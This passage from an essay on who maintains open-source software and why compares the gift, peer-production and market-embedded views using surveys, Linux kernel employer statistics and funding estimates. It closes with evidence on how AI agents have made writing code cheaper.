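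This shows that people will do boring work in small pieces. A volunteer can proofread one page and never come back, and the next volunteer needs no special knowledge to continue. Much of a maintainer's work is different, because judging a change or tracing a fault requires someone who knows the whole program and will still be there next month. This work is hard to divide, which is a bigger problem than its dullness, and by Benkler's own conditions peer production should struggle with it. The survival of Linux does not settle whether peer production can do this work, since companies pay many of its developers.

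Nesbitt also reports that more than half the packages in the public registries he tracks have a single maintainer. A project with one maintainer doesn't look much like a large collaboration. Benkler could answer that the collaboration takes place between packages, since each is a small module that npm combines with others automatically whenever a programmer installs something. Left-pad fits this description well, but it also shows the weakness of automatic integration, because nobody had the job of checking whether so much should depend on one person.

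### A commons inside a market economy

In *Commons-Based Peer Production in the Work of Yochai Benkler*, Papadimitropoulos finds a tension in Benkler's politics. Benkler accepts that markets and states will remain, yet in later work he hopes that peer production will come to run as much of the world as possible, without explaining how. Meanwhile, companies profit from open-source code, and most contributors still need to earn a living. Papadimitropoulos endorses a related criticism by the political economist Massimo De Angelis, that the digital commons depends on material production, because computers need energy and minerals and programmers need food.

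Benkler claims in the 2002 article only that peer production is a distinct method with certain advantages, and says he does not expect it to replace markets or firms, so the point about politics is not a sound objection to the article. He also partly answers the point about corporate control. In *Peer Production and Cooperation*, a later handbook chapter, he describes how the volunteer editors of the travel guide Wikitravel fell out with the company that owned the site. The licence let them copy everything they had written to a new site, Wikivoyage, and continue working there. Contributors' ability to take the work elsewhere limits the power of a company that hosts a project.

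The right to leave protects the code better than it protects the people who maintain it. Maintainers who fork a project to escape a company's control do not take their salaries with them, and De Angelis's point about eating then applies. Benkler acknowledges in *The Economics of Social Production*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Networks*, that peer production draws on the part of life people keep for social and psychological needs, and that "someone needs to work for money" the rest of the time.

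He therefore does not claim sense 4, that production is independent of market income. He also does not claim sense 3, since he counts IBM's paid work on open-source projects as part of the phenomenon. He does claim sense 1, because the code has to be free for anyone to use, and sense 2 for some contributors. The handbook chapter puts non-monetary motives at about half of all motives in open source.

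Benkler's main claim is about who or what directs the work, which the four senses leave out. He argues that even if most contributors hoped their code would bring them consulting contracts, they could not decide which project to join or which bug to fix from that hope alone. Someone can earn a living from open source and still choose tasks without direction from prices or managers. But some work on open-source code does not count as a third way by this test. If a manager at Oracle tells an engineer which part of Linux to improve, the firm has directed the work in the ordinary way, even though anyone may use the result.

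## The view that maintainers' work is part of the market economy

While Benkler asks who decides what contributors work on, other writers ask how contributors can afford to do the work. They conclude that open source is embedded labour, meaning work that looks voluntary but depends on wages, careers, customers or firms' interests. Most of them are economists and business writers, but they include Raymond, who wrote another essay on who pays programmers' salaries a year after describing programmers as a gift culture.

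### What "embedded" means

The word comes from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that production and trade in earlier societies were part of family, religious and political life, and that under modern capitalism social life had to adapt to markets instead. Hodgson (2016), in *Karl Polanyi on Economy and Society*, points out that Polanyi distinguished the economic sphere from the social by motive, associating the first with material gain and the second with norms of reciprocity and redistribution. This distinction is hard to apply to open source, where someone may write code for fun during paid working hours.

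The sociologist Mark Granovetter thought Polanyi's followers overstated the change. *Economic Action and Social Structure* (Granovetter 1985) argues that older economies were less embedded in social relations than those followers claimed, and that modern economies are more embedded than economists allow. People decide what to buy and whom to trust within ongoing relationships. Granovetter (2005) later defined economic action as socially embedded to the extent that it depends on action or institutions with non-economic goals.

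In Polanyi's view, a volunteer open-source project would adapt to its contributors' jobs. In Granovetter's, some of those jobs would come through friendships and trust built in the project.

This view is trivial if it means only that maintainers need an income. Birdwatchers need one too, and nobody concludes that birdwatching is part of the market economy. To make the view informative, its supporters have to show that changes in wages, careers or customers affect how much code people share, or which code. They have proposed several ways this could happen.

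### Code as evidence of skill

The economists Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, assume that a programmer joins a project only if it brings a net benefit:

net benefit = (current benefit − current cost) + (later benefit − later cost)

Contributors mainly give up time. A freelancer loses paid hours, and a student may take longer to finish a degree. The immediate benefits are enjoying the work and using the result. Later benefits include job offers, access to investors and recognition from other programmers. Lerner and Tirole group these later benefits as the incentive to signal, which means doing something that lets other people infer a talent they can't observe directly.

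They say this incentive is stronger when the people the programmer wants to impress can see the performance, when effort makes a large difference to it, and when it reveals a lot about talent. Nobody outside a bank will see a brilliant repair to its internal software, and a task that every programmer does equally well doesn't show who is talented.

Open code meets these conditions better than closed code. Outsiders can tell whether a closed program works, but not who wrote which part or how hard it was to write. In an open project, they can read each person's contribution and judge whether it was clever. Contributors also work without a supervisor, which makes credit easier to assign, and they can use much of the same knowledge in another job. Companies have some reason to hide their programmers' work. When Apple stopped crediting key programmers in its products, one reason cited was the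 fear that competitors would hire them away.

The theory predicts that volunteers will prefer projects that many other programmers already follow, and will work more on operating systems and programming languages than on technical support for beginners, who cannot judge good code. Volunteers may also abandon a project too soon once it becomes less popular, as many developers of XEmacs, a variant of the Emacs editor, appear to have done.

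As evidence, Lerner and Tirole report that companies such as IBM hired many Apache contributors, and they list nine well-known open-source programmers who went on to found or work for technology companies. This shows that open-source work can lead to a good job, but not that people do it for that reason. The nine are also unlikely to be typical, because they are famous for having succeeded. Lerner and Tirole note that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, did not expect the shares that Linux companies later gave him. Grouping career and recognition together also obscures the difference between selling one's labour and earning prestige.

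Schwarz and Takhteyev (2009), in *Half a Century of Public Software Institutions*, raise the broader objection that aspiring novelists also need to show publishers what they can do, but this has not produced a large body of free literature. Lerner and Tirole use much the same argument against altruism, asking why programmers should be more generous than people in other industries. The argument works about equally well against both explanations, so a good theory also has to identify what is special about software.

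### Users who write what they need

Software is unusual in that many of its users can improve it themselves. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, found that users of scientific instruments had invented many of the important improvements to them. Users know what they need and run into faults as they work, whereas a manufacturer has to learn about both from them. Users who have solved their own problem often lose little by telling others how, since they keep the solution and may not compete with the people who copy it.

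Three of the four projects that Lerner and Tirole studied began with problems their founders had at work, although the founders did not set out to sell software. Larry Wall wrote the programming language Perl after his employer, Burroughs, asked him to keep two computers synchronized and produce reports from them. Eric Allman wrote the forerunner of the mail program Sendmail because the computer networks at Berkeley used incompatible addresses. Apache's founders ran websites, and the makers of their existing server software did not respond to their suggestions. Linus Torvalds began the fourth project, Linux, out of curiosity.

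Raymond explains why someone who has improved a program for their own use might submit the change to the project. If fitting the change into each new version takes two hours and the project publishes six versions a year, keeping it private takes twelve hours a year. Preparing it for the maintainers might take three hours once, so a selfish programmer would submit it. But the maintainers then have to look after the change, so this explains why people contribute code better than it explains why anyone maintains it.

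Von Hippel and Karim Lakhani also studied the people who answered Apache users' questions for free. They found that the helpers often learned something themselves, so helping was usually only a small burden.

### Companies that need the program to work

In *The Magic Cauldron*, Raymond distinguishes between a program's use value, its worth as a tool, and its sale value, its worth as something to sell. A bank's program for calculating interest may have a high use value and no sale value. Raymond estimates that about 95 percent of code is of this kind, which companies write for themselves. His evidence is informal, based on counting newspaper job advertisements and asking conference audiences, but he says his conclusions would hardly change if the share were 80 percent. Publishing source code threatens only sale value, so most companies that pay programmers would lose no sales by publishing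 theirs.

Companies that need the same software can gain by sharing the cost of writing it, as the companies behind Apache did. Suppose ten companies each need a web server that would cost $200,000 to write. If they write one together, each pays $20,000 plus the cost of working with the others. Each would save even more by letting the other nine pay. Raymond replies that a company with a website to run often needs a feature by a certain date and cannot know whether anyone else will write it in time.

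Sharing software can also reduce risk. Two programmers at Cisco, which makes networking equipment, wrote a system that sent a document to another printer if the first one ran out of paper. They realised that they would both leave Cisco one day and nobody there would then know how to maintain it. They urged their manager to let them publish the system, so that programmers at other companies would use it and keep it working. Cisco did not sell printing software, so publishing the system would not reduce its sales.

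Schwarz and Takhteyev describe another risk, which economists call hold-up. A company that buys a closed payroll program has to train staff and connect the program to its other systems. If accounting rules change, only the seller can update the program, because only the seller has the source code. The seller can then charge far more than the update costs to write, because switching would waste what the company spent on training. Companies that foresee this may write their own program instead, which they can then share at little cost.

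Hold-up gives a better answer to the question about novels, because readers don't build a business around a novel and then need its author to revise it. It also fits the pattern Schwarz and Takhteyev found in 2009, when all ten of the most popular programming languages had an open-source version and none of the ten most popular computer games did. A company may depend on a programming language for decades, but players can stop playing a game.

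### Making the other product free

A company can also profit from free software by selling a complement to it, meaning a product that is worth more when the other gets cheaper. In *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky gives the example of cheap flights to Miami, which increase demand for hotel rooms there. He argues that companies therefore try to make their products' complements as cheap as possible, and that this explains most of the large sums they spend on open source.

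IBM was becoming a consulting business, and customers who pay less for software have more to spend on consultants. Transmeta, which made processors, employed Torvalds and let him spend about half his time on Linux. A computer needs both a processor and an operating system, so a free operating system leaves the buyer more money for the processor. Sun and Hewlett-Packard sold computers, and they paid the company Ximian to improve Gnome, a free system of windows and menus.

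Lerner and Tirole add that a company should give away a program it already sells only if doing so would raise its profit from related products or services by more than the profit it gives up. If it earns $1 million a year from a database, for example, giving the database away would have to raise its profit from hosting by more than $1 million. The company gives up least when the program is already losing to a competitor. Netscape's browser brought in only 13 percent of the company's revenue, and that share was falling, when Microsoft released Internet Explorer. Netscape published the browser's code in 1998, partly to keep Microsoft from controlling the market for web servers as well.

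This theory describes what would be profitable, which managers do not always recognize. Spolsky concedes that Netscape's managers may just have gone along with their programmers. He also thinks that Sun, which sold hardware, made a mistake in promoting Java, a language that let programs run on any company's computers. The theory's more useful prediction is that a company's support will last only as long as the other product makes money. Because competitors benefit from the same free software, each company will also spend less on it than it is worth to all of them together. Lerner and Tirole expected such support to stay limited unless the companies formed a consortium, as they now have for Linux with the Linux Foundation.

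### The objection that the terms are unfair

Some critics accept that open source is part of the market economy but object to the terms on which it takes part. In her essay *Free Labor* (2000), the media theorist Tiziana Terranova discusses the volunteers who helped run the internet company America Online. In 1999 seven of its roughly 15,000 volunteers asked the US Department of Labor to investigate whether the company owed them back wages. Terranova argues that people can give such labour willingly, enjoy it and still be exploited. In her account the digital economy depended on unpaid work from the start, and she does not think companies took over a culture once free of commerce.

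Benjamin Birkinbine applies a similar criticism to software in *Incorporating the Digital Commons* (2020). A company can profit from code without closing it. Red Hat, for example, built a large business on software that anyone may copy. Birkinbine emphasizes the unequal power of volunteers and the companies that sponsor their projects. Osborne's thesis, *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), extends this research to AI. It classifies companies' commercial reasons for donating 43 pieces of AI software to the Linux Foundation and examines how competitors work together on shared tools.

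Whether this is exploitation depends on what one thinks companies owe. Hansson enjoyed writing Rails and wants nothing from the businesses that use it, and their profits do not make him poorer. The criticism is stronger for maintenance. Someone who published a small package for fun may find years later that large companies rely on it and expect prompt repairs, which the maintainer never agreed to provide. An open licence lets the maintainer walk away, but that is a poor remedy for someone who cares about the project and wants help with it.

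### Maintainers whom nobody is watching

Work on a package can signal a programmer's skill only if other people notice it, and for most packages nobody does. An employer seems unlikely to choose a programmer because of left-pad, for example. Under Lerner and Tirole's own conditions, work on an obscure package brings little career benefit, yet many people do it.

One reply is that a small audience can be enough, since a company that depends on an obscure package has good reason to hire the one person who understands it. Another is that career motives could account for much of the code even if they were rare among contributors. In a survey of 25 million lines of code that Lerner and Tirole cite, more than three-quarters of nearly 13,000 contributors had made a single contribution, while the most productive tenth had written 72 percent of the code. An obscure package may also be useful in its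 author's own job, which is von Hippel's explanation.

That explanation is also incomplete, because some people go on maintaining a package for years after they stop using it. Lerner and Tirole partly explain this by arguing that the hardest part of joining a project is learning how it works. Someone who already knows the code may fix in ten minutes what would take a stranger a day. Continuing therefore takes little effort, but maintainers still need a reason to do it. Pride or a sense of duty seems more likely than a hope of being hired, and the gift view explains those motives better.

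No behaviour could count against the embedded view if its supporters treated pride as an investment in reputation. They would do better to accept these maintainers as exceptions and ask how much software depends on them. The view can also be tested, because if signalling matters, programmers should contribute more when they are about to look for a job and less once they have one.

### What the view denies

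People who hold this view reject sense 4, that production is independent of market income and demand. They accept sense 1, the zero price, because a company wants its product's complement to be free. Spolsky adds that free software still uses scarce volunteer time, and hours spent on one project are not available for another.

They can partly accept the other two senses. Many contributors receive no pay for their work on a project, as sense 3 requires, even if they hope it will lead to a better job. Sense 2 is false of a company that gives away a database to sell hosting, and of a programmer who publishes code to attract clients. But it can be true of Wall, who wanted to get through his work at Burroughs, and of a salaried engineer who likes improving Linux. A person's motive can lie outside the market even when the market supplies the time and money for the work.

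### Signals, complements and income when code is cheap

Lerner and Tirole's conditions imply that AI should make code a weaker signal of a programmer's ability. Suppose half of all applicants for a job are strong programmers, and that 80 percent of the strong ones but only 10 percent of the weak ones could write a certain library. An employer who sees the library can be 89 percent sure that its author is strong. If coding agents raise those figures to 90 and 60 percent, the employer can be only 60 percent sure. Programmers would then have less reason to publish code to get hired. Employers might look instead for skill in judging code and keeping it working, the abilities that Paola expects to bring status, although these take longer to assess than a few files of code.

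Companies would also have less reason to share the work of writing code. If an agent could write the $200,000 web server for $2,000, a company would save less than $2,000 on writing it by joining the other nine, and might spend more than that on meetings. Hold-up would be less of a threat as well, because a company could replace a seller's program instead of paying whatever the seller asked. Maintenance could still be worth sharing. Raymond estimates that it makes up more than three-quarters of what companies pay programmers to do, and it may stay expensive even if code becomes cheap to write.

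Companies that sell computing power or access to AI models should gain from more free software to run, so they have a reason to fund it. A company that gives away a library and sells advice on using it is in a worse position, because an AI agent can give the advice. It may also lose the chance to advertise to users who never visit its website. The economists Whitacre answered had this last danger in mind.

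The effect of lower incomes is harder to predict. Programmers who lost their jobs to AI might contribute more to impress employers, at least until their savings ran out. Programmers whose employers still needed a project would keep working on it during office hours. The embedded view therefore predicts that a project will lose maintainers when the business that pays them fails, even if the software is still gaining users.

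## Who writes open-source code, why they do it and who pays them

Supporters of the gift view rely largely on what a few well-known programmers have said about themselves, while supporters of the embedded view rely on famous projects and on what it would be rational to do. Surveys of contributors and records of who employs them are better evidence. They help show whether open-source software is "outside the market" in sense 2 (its makers are not moved by the prospect of a sale) and sense 3 (nobody pays them for making it).

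### A survey that both sides can cite

One of the most cited surveys is Lakhani and Wolf's *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (2005). In late 2001 and spring 2002, they e-mailed programmers on SourceForge, a site that hosted open-source projects before GitHub existed. They left out projects that had no code yet or only one developer. About a third of the people they reached replied, giving usable answers from 684 people in 287 projects.

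Each respondent chose up to three reasons for working on a particular project. The last two columns separate volunteers from contributors whom Lakhani and Wolf classed as paid.

| Reason | All (%) | Volunteers (%) | Paid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is intellectually stimulating to write | 45 | 46 | 43 |
| To improve programming skills | 41 | 46 | 33 |
| Needs the program for work | 34 | 19 | 56 |
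| Source code should be open | 33 | 35 | 31 |
| Needs the program outside work | 30 | 37 | 19 |
| Feels obliged to give something back | 29 | 30 | 27 |
| To enhance professional status | 18 | 14 | 23 |
| To enhance reputation among open-source programmers | 11 | 12 | 10 |

Reputation among other programmers, the main motive in Raymond's theory, ranked last of these motives. Stimulation ranked first, but 59 percent of respondents needed the program for something, so many of them also fit von Hippel's description of users who write the software they need.

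Lakhani and Wolf also asked people to compare the project with the time they had felt most creative. About 61 percent said the project was at least as creative. In a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, this feeling had the strongest positive link with the hours people had spent on the project in the past week. The link was about twice as strong as the one for payment. Lakhani and Wolf treated creativity as a form of enjoyment and concluded that enjoyment was the main driver of effort.

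That conclusion is less certain than its fame suggests. Spending more hours on a project may lead people to find it more creative, rather than the reverse. All the factors together explained only 18 percent of the variation in hours. The regression also used the logarithm of hours, which is undefined for zero, and a quarter of respondents had spent no time on the project that week. Lakhani and Wolf replaced each zero with 0.00005. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 0.00005 hours to one hour is more than two and a half times as large as the step from one hour to forty. The regression therefore mostly separates people who had worked on the project that week from people who had not, and does little to explain why some worked much longer than others.

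Supporters of the embedded view can cite another finding from the same survey, that about 40 percent of contributors were paid. Only 13 percent had received direct payment for the project. Most of the other paid contributors had a supervisor who knew they worked on it during office hours. This definition of "paid" covers both an engineer whose whole job was the project and someone whose manager tolerated an occasional hour on a hobby. Another 17 percent worked on the project during office hours without their supervisor knowing, and count as volunteers unless someone also paid them directly.

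Paid contributors spent an average of 17.7 hours a week on all their open-source projects, compared with 11.7 for volunteers. If paid contributors made up 40 percent of all contributors, they supplied about half the hours.

Both sides can cite the survey accurately because many paid contributors also enjoyed the work. They were about as likely as volunteers to call the code stimulating, and Lakhani and Wolf found no significant difference in how creative the two groups felt. For many paid contributors, sense 2 may have been true even though sense 3 was false.

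### How motives have shifted

Over the next two decades, companies moved into open source and GitHub made contributions easier to see. In *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021), Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues put questions from three of the early surveys, including Lakhani and Wolf's, to 242 contributors in the summer of 2020. About 93 percent agreed that they contributed to improve their skills, and an average of 91 percent agreed with the statements about fun. Two-thirds wanted better career opportunities, but only 28 percent gave payment as a reason.

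These percentages are much higher than Lakhani and Wolf's because respondents could agree with any number of statements. Gerosa and colleagues therefore compared how the motives ranked. Among the motives both surveys asked about, reputation rose from tenth to fifth, liking the development team rose from seventh to third, and needing the program for work fell from third to seventh.

Some of this shift may be due to differences in who answered the surveys. Lakhani and Wolf drew most of their sample from SourceForge's records, whereas almost half of the 2020 respondents followed a link on Twitter. People who talk to other programmers on social media probably care more than most about companionship and reputation. A rise in social motives is plausible, since GitHub shows each person's contributions to everyone, but the evidence for it is weak.

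The 2020 survey has better evidence on how motives change, because Gerosa and colleagues asked the same people why they had started and why they continued. Answering in their own words, 29 percent said they had started because they needed the software, and 22 percent gave that as a reason for continuing. The share citing fun rose from 9 to 19 percent, and the share citing altruism rose from 18 to 27 percent. Some people seem to start with a problem to solve and stay because they enjoy the work or like helping, which may explain the long-serving maintainers whom von Hippel's account leaves out.

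Two other motives varied greatly with experience. Of the 63 people with three years' experience or less, 12 continued for the sake of their careers, compared with 1 of the 65 people with fifteen years or more. Four people in the less experienced group continued because of pay, compared with 16 in the more experienced group. Lerner and Tirole's signalling theory predicts roughly this pattern. However, the numbers are small, and Gerosa and colleagues did not follow the same people over time. Novices who contributed to get a job may have left once they had got one or had failed to get one.

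### Motives and the work people do

Surveys like these show what people say motivates them, which may have little to do with how much they contribute. Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026) examined the link between motivation and contribution in *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies. Their main analysis covers 9,632 people in 29 samples, 18 of them from open source and the rest from related activities such as citizen science. They separated intrinsic motivation (doing something out of enjoyment, interest or a sense of duty) from extrinsic motivation (doing it for a separate reward).

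Omidmand and Nosratabadi found that effort had a correlation of 0.21 with intrinsic motivation and 0.28 with extrinsic motivation, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The difference is small enough to be chance, but many researchers expected intrinsic motivation to predict effort better. Squaring the correlations shows that intrinsic motivation accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in effort and extrinsic motivation for about 8 percent, so neither predicts well how hard someone will work.

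Intrinsic motives predicted whether people *planned* to continue much better than extrinsic ones did, with a correlation of 0.49 against 0.32. Volunteers who love a project may intend to work on it and then not find the time, while an employer sets time aside. This contrast between plans and effort is less certain than the other results, because it is no longer statistically significant when one dissertation with an unusually high correlation is excluded.

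Intrinsic motivation also correlated more strongly with effort when contributors reported their own effort (0.25) than when researchers took it from a platform's records (0.17). For extrinsic motivation, the correlation was 0.28 either way. People may exaggerate the motives that reflect well on them, or enthusiasts may overestimate their hours. Lakhani and Wolf relied on respondents' own reports of both creativity and hours, so their result is open to both errors.

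These findings support the embedded view less than the word "extrinsic" suggests. Omidmand and Nosratabadi count reputation as extrinsic, but Raymond considers it the reward that makes a gift culture work. Career and skill-building motives, which are closest to Lerner and Tirole's theory, had the weakest correlation with effort of the eight factors studied, at 0.11, though only four samples measured them. Needing the program oneself was grouped with returning a favour, and this combined motive had no reliable link with effort, perhaps because users have little reason to do more once they have fixed the fault that bothered them.

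Money had one of the stronger links, and it was stronger for people who were paid (0.34) than for those who only wanted or expected payment (0.17). Pay seems to matter largely because it gives people time. People who were more interested in money, or earned more from the project, also tended to report more enjoyment (a correlation of 0.21). Omidmand and Nosratabadi suggest that companies hire volunteers who already like the work, which would make many contributors both enthusiasts and employees.

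### How many people receive money

In the 2020 survey, 61 percent of contributors received no money for open-source work. Another 12 percent were mostly unpaid, 9 percent did similar amounts of paid and unpaid work, and 18 percent were mostly or entirely paid. That makes 39 percent who received at least something. (Gerosa and colleagues put the share at 26 percent in their text, apparently because they left out the mostly unpaid group.)

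Comparing these figures with Lakhani and Wolf's can't show whether open source has become more professional, because the surveys used different questions and samples. The 39 percent here is close to their 40 percent of paid contributors, which would suggest that nothing changed in two decades, but it is three times the 13 percent who received direct payment, which would suggest that paid work tripled. Both surveys also covered contributors in general, who may differ from maintainers.

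A headcount of contributors gives equal weight to someone who sends one correction and someone who works on a project all week. Records of the code itself avoid that problem, and the best known are for Linux.

### Who writes Linux

*Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) counted 14,251 changes by 2,362 developers in the April 2026 release of the Linux kernel and identified 225 employers of those developers. Intel's employees wrote 10.8 percent of the changes, Google's 7.5 percent and AMD's 6.6 percent. People with no employer wrote 4.2 percent. For another 11.7 percent, Corbet could not find out who, if anyone, employed the developers. People with a known employer or a consulting business wrote the remaining 84 percent.

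Employees have an even larger share of the maintainers' work. Maintainers sign off each change they accept into their part of the kernel, and Corbet counted these signatures for release 6.19, which came out two months earlier. Only 1.6 percent came from people with no employer, and 3.1 percent came from people whose employer he did not know. Meta's employees wrote 2.6 percent of the changes in that release but signed off 11.8 percent of those that other people had written.

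This fits Benkler's expectation that firms with other sources of income might have to take on integration work. Newcomers still play a marginal role, and 489 people contributed for the first time in release 7.0. But of the 5,424 people whose first contribution went into a release between 2019 and mid-2022, 36 percent never contributed to another.

The kernel figures are weak evidence that volunteers are still disappearing. LWN, the news site that publishes Corbet's counts, attributed 6.5 percent of the changes in release 6.16, from July 2025, to people with no employer and 8.8 percent to people whose employer is unknown. By release 7.0 the first share had fallen and the second had risen, but their sum rose only from 15.3 to 15.9 percent. Volunteers may have become harder to identify. Corbet thinks the growing number of people whose employer is unknown almost certainly reflects the recent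 rise in newcomers.

Counting changes has its own faults. AMD's share is 6.6 percent by number of changes but 17.2 percent by lines changed, partly because one developer's work on the company's graphics driver accounted for 8.4 percent of all the lines in the release. Neither method measures time. A volunteer who spends ten evenings tracing a fault and then corrects one line adds one change, while an employee who renames something in forty files may add forty. We also can't tell from an author's employer whether a manager asked for the change. Some kernel developers would probably do part of the same work unpaid, and for that part the gift view and the embedded view are hardest to tell apart.

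### What companies spend

The best-known estimate of how much organisations invest in open source as a whole comes from the *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* (Boysel, Nagle and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers. According to the Linux Foundation's *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024*, 501 organisations responded, and the median one invested $520,600 a year. Together the respondents invested $1.7 billion, from which the researchers estimated that all organisations invest $7.7 billion a year. Employees' labour makes up 86 percent of the value contributed, according to a reader's *Opinionated summary of the 2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*. If that share holds for the full estimate, employees' time is worth about $6.6 billion a year and all other contributions $1.1 billion.

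The $7.7 billion is only a rough estimate, because almost four-fifths of it is extrapolated from the $1.7 billion that respondents reported. Those figures are self-reported, and organisations that care about open source were presumably more likely to answer. A small number of organisations also account for most of the reported spending. Half of the respondents spent no more than the median, so even if all 501 gave a figure, the lower half contributed at most about $130 million of the $1.7 billion.

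Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated that writing every widely used open-source package once would cost $4.15 billion. Companies' estimated annual spending is nearly twice that, and even a much smaller figure would be large by comparison. Companies are very unlikely to spend that much each year writing the same packages. Unless one of the estimates is badly wrong, most of the money must pay for maintenance or for software that the $4.15 billion leaves out, such as Linux.

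The funding survey is strong evidence against a general version of sense 3, since companies pay for a great deal of open-source work. But the survey doesn't measure what share of the work they pay for, because nobody added up the volunteers' hours.

### Professionalisation

Writers on open source often describe a long shift from volunteers to salaried staff, which they usually call professionalisation. *Generative AI and the division of labor in Knowledge Work* (Lefrere, Poinsignon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on this shift. It cites a study of the Rust programming language in which paid contributors made changes more often than volunteers and were more likely to add new features. This fits poorly with the common view that volunteers take the interesting jobs and leave the dull ones to employees. Volunteers in the Rust study mostly attributed the difference to their paid colleagues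 having more time and bigger budgets.

Lefrere and colleagues compared "institutional" and independent developers on GitHub. They started with a million randomly chosen accounts and removed organisations and people with almost no activity, which left about 47,000 developers. They classed developers as institutional if they named an employer on their profile or had contributed to at least one project that an organisation owned, and 28 percent met this definition. On average the institutional developers had more public projects than the independent ones, and their projects drew more than twice as many outside contributors.

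The 28 percent is a poor estimate of how many developers have a salary for open-source work, because the label is only loosely related to being paid. A nurse who lists a hospital on her profile and programs at weekends would count as institutional, as would a student who once corrected a spelling mistake in Google's documentation. A salaried developer with an empty profile might count as independent.

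The two groups may still differ in how they respond to change. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, both groups had fewer active public projects, and the number fell about 6 percent more among institutional developers. Lefrere and colleagues suggest that companies had kept many small projects public as advertising and then found cheaper ways to advertise. They have no direct evidence of companies' reasons, and they call their results preliminary. But the embedded view does predict that developers with corporate ties will react more strongly to changes in the business case for sharing code.

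The evidence that professionalisation has made pay a stronger motive is weak. Omidmand and Nosratabadi expected the link between money and effort to grow as companies hired more developers, but they found no change in samples first reported between 2002 and 2026.

### Packages with one maintainer

Linux is not typical of open source. More than half of the packages in the public registries have a single maintainer, and most of them have no foundation or group of companies behind them. Research covers these packages poorly. Lakhani and Wolf excluded projects with one developer because they wanted to study people who had to coordinate with others. Kernel statistics do not include such packages, and a company may use hundreds of them without knowing it.

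The single-maintainer figure counts every package equally, including the many that almost nobody installs. It also doesn't distinguish unpaid maintainers from paid ones, some of whom may be employees publishing tools from work. Since a small share of developers accounts for nearly all of the value to users, most packages could disappear without much effect. But a small package can matter a great deal, as left-pad did, and if its only maintainer loses interest, there is no co-maintainer to take over.

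### Which view fits which part

The embedded view fits the large shared projects best. Companies employ most of the people who write Linux and nearly all of those who decide what goes into it, so sense 3 is false there. Sense 4 is probably false too, since volunteers alone could hardly replace that much labour. The employees may enjoy the work as much as volunteers do, so the gift view may still be partly right about motives, even though it is wrong about money in this case.

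Motives and funding are more mixed in projects with several developers and no dominant sponsor. Lakhani and Wolf studied such projects, and their respondents needed the software, liked writing it and often wrote it on their employer's time. No single view explains these projects, but Benkler's comes closest because it allows people to join for different reasons as long as they can choose their own tasks.

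The gift view is most plausible for packages with one maintainer, who often earns no salary for the work and has little audience to impress. Von Hippel's rival explanation also fits these packages, since many began as solutions to their authors' own problems. The 2020 survey suggests that need matters more at the start and fun or altruism matters more later. Sense 4 probably fails even here, because most of these maintainers depend on a paid job elsewhere.

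## How much cheaper AI has made code, and what has been built with it

The sole maintainer of a package writes code, checks it, merges other people's changes and fixes bugs for years afterwards. AI has made writing code much cheaper. Its effect on the rest of the work is less clear, and most predictions about open source depend on that effect.

### Five costs

Software takes time or money to write, check, integrate, run and maintain. Checking means making sure the code does what it should, and integrating means making it work with the rest of the program and with other systems. Running it requires paying for computers, and maintaining it means repairing faults and keeping up with changes in its dependencies. Benkler's integration cost includes both checking and combining, but AI may not affect the two equally.

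*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) lists similar costs and adds the expected cost of failure. If a generated program stops working for an hour, a hobbyist may not notice, but a bank could lose a lot of money. The same code can therefore cost a bank more than it costs a hobbyist.

Raymond estimated that maintenance makes up more than three-quarters of programmers' paid work. If that is still right, a company that could write all its new programs for free would save less than a quarter of what it spends on programmers. The saving could be larger in practice, because maintenance also involves writing code.

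### Longer tasks at lower prices

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task an agent completes in half of its attempts, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and doubles about every 3.6 months.

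METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the basic method. METR hires professionals to attempt most of the tasks and times the ones who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task several times, fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a maintainer for 27 hours, because the tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. The professionals are also new to each task, so someone who already knew the program might finish much sooner. The horizon also depends on the success rate required. Malo and colleagues cite METR's earlier figures for a model released in April 2026, whose horizon was 17.4 hours at 50 percent success but 3.1 hours at 80 percent.

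Agents do much worse on the work that AI companies' own employees give them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The comparison exaggerates METR's error, because the 26.7 hours was projected from other benchmarks, not measured by METR. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible. But a gap that large is good evidence that agents are less capable in ordinary work than their results on tidy tasks suggest.

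The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler finds that errors in the times recorded for humans to complete the tasks could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but could change their doubling time by less than 10 percent.

Prices have fallen as well. The cheapest way to solve at least 60 percent of the problems in Aider, a coding benchmark, cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025.

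### What programmers gain

An agent's time horizon does not measure how much time a programmer saves because, as METR (2026) points out, people also spend time writing instructions, waiting for the agent and checking its output.

In METR's best-known study of whether AI saves developers time, run between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI. The tools have changed so much since then that this result is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that began in August 2025. In that trial, developers from the first study took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits 4 percent less, although both margins of error included a slowdown.

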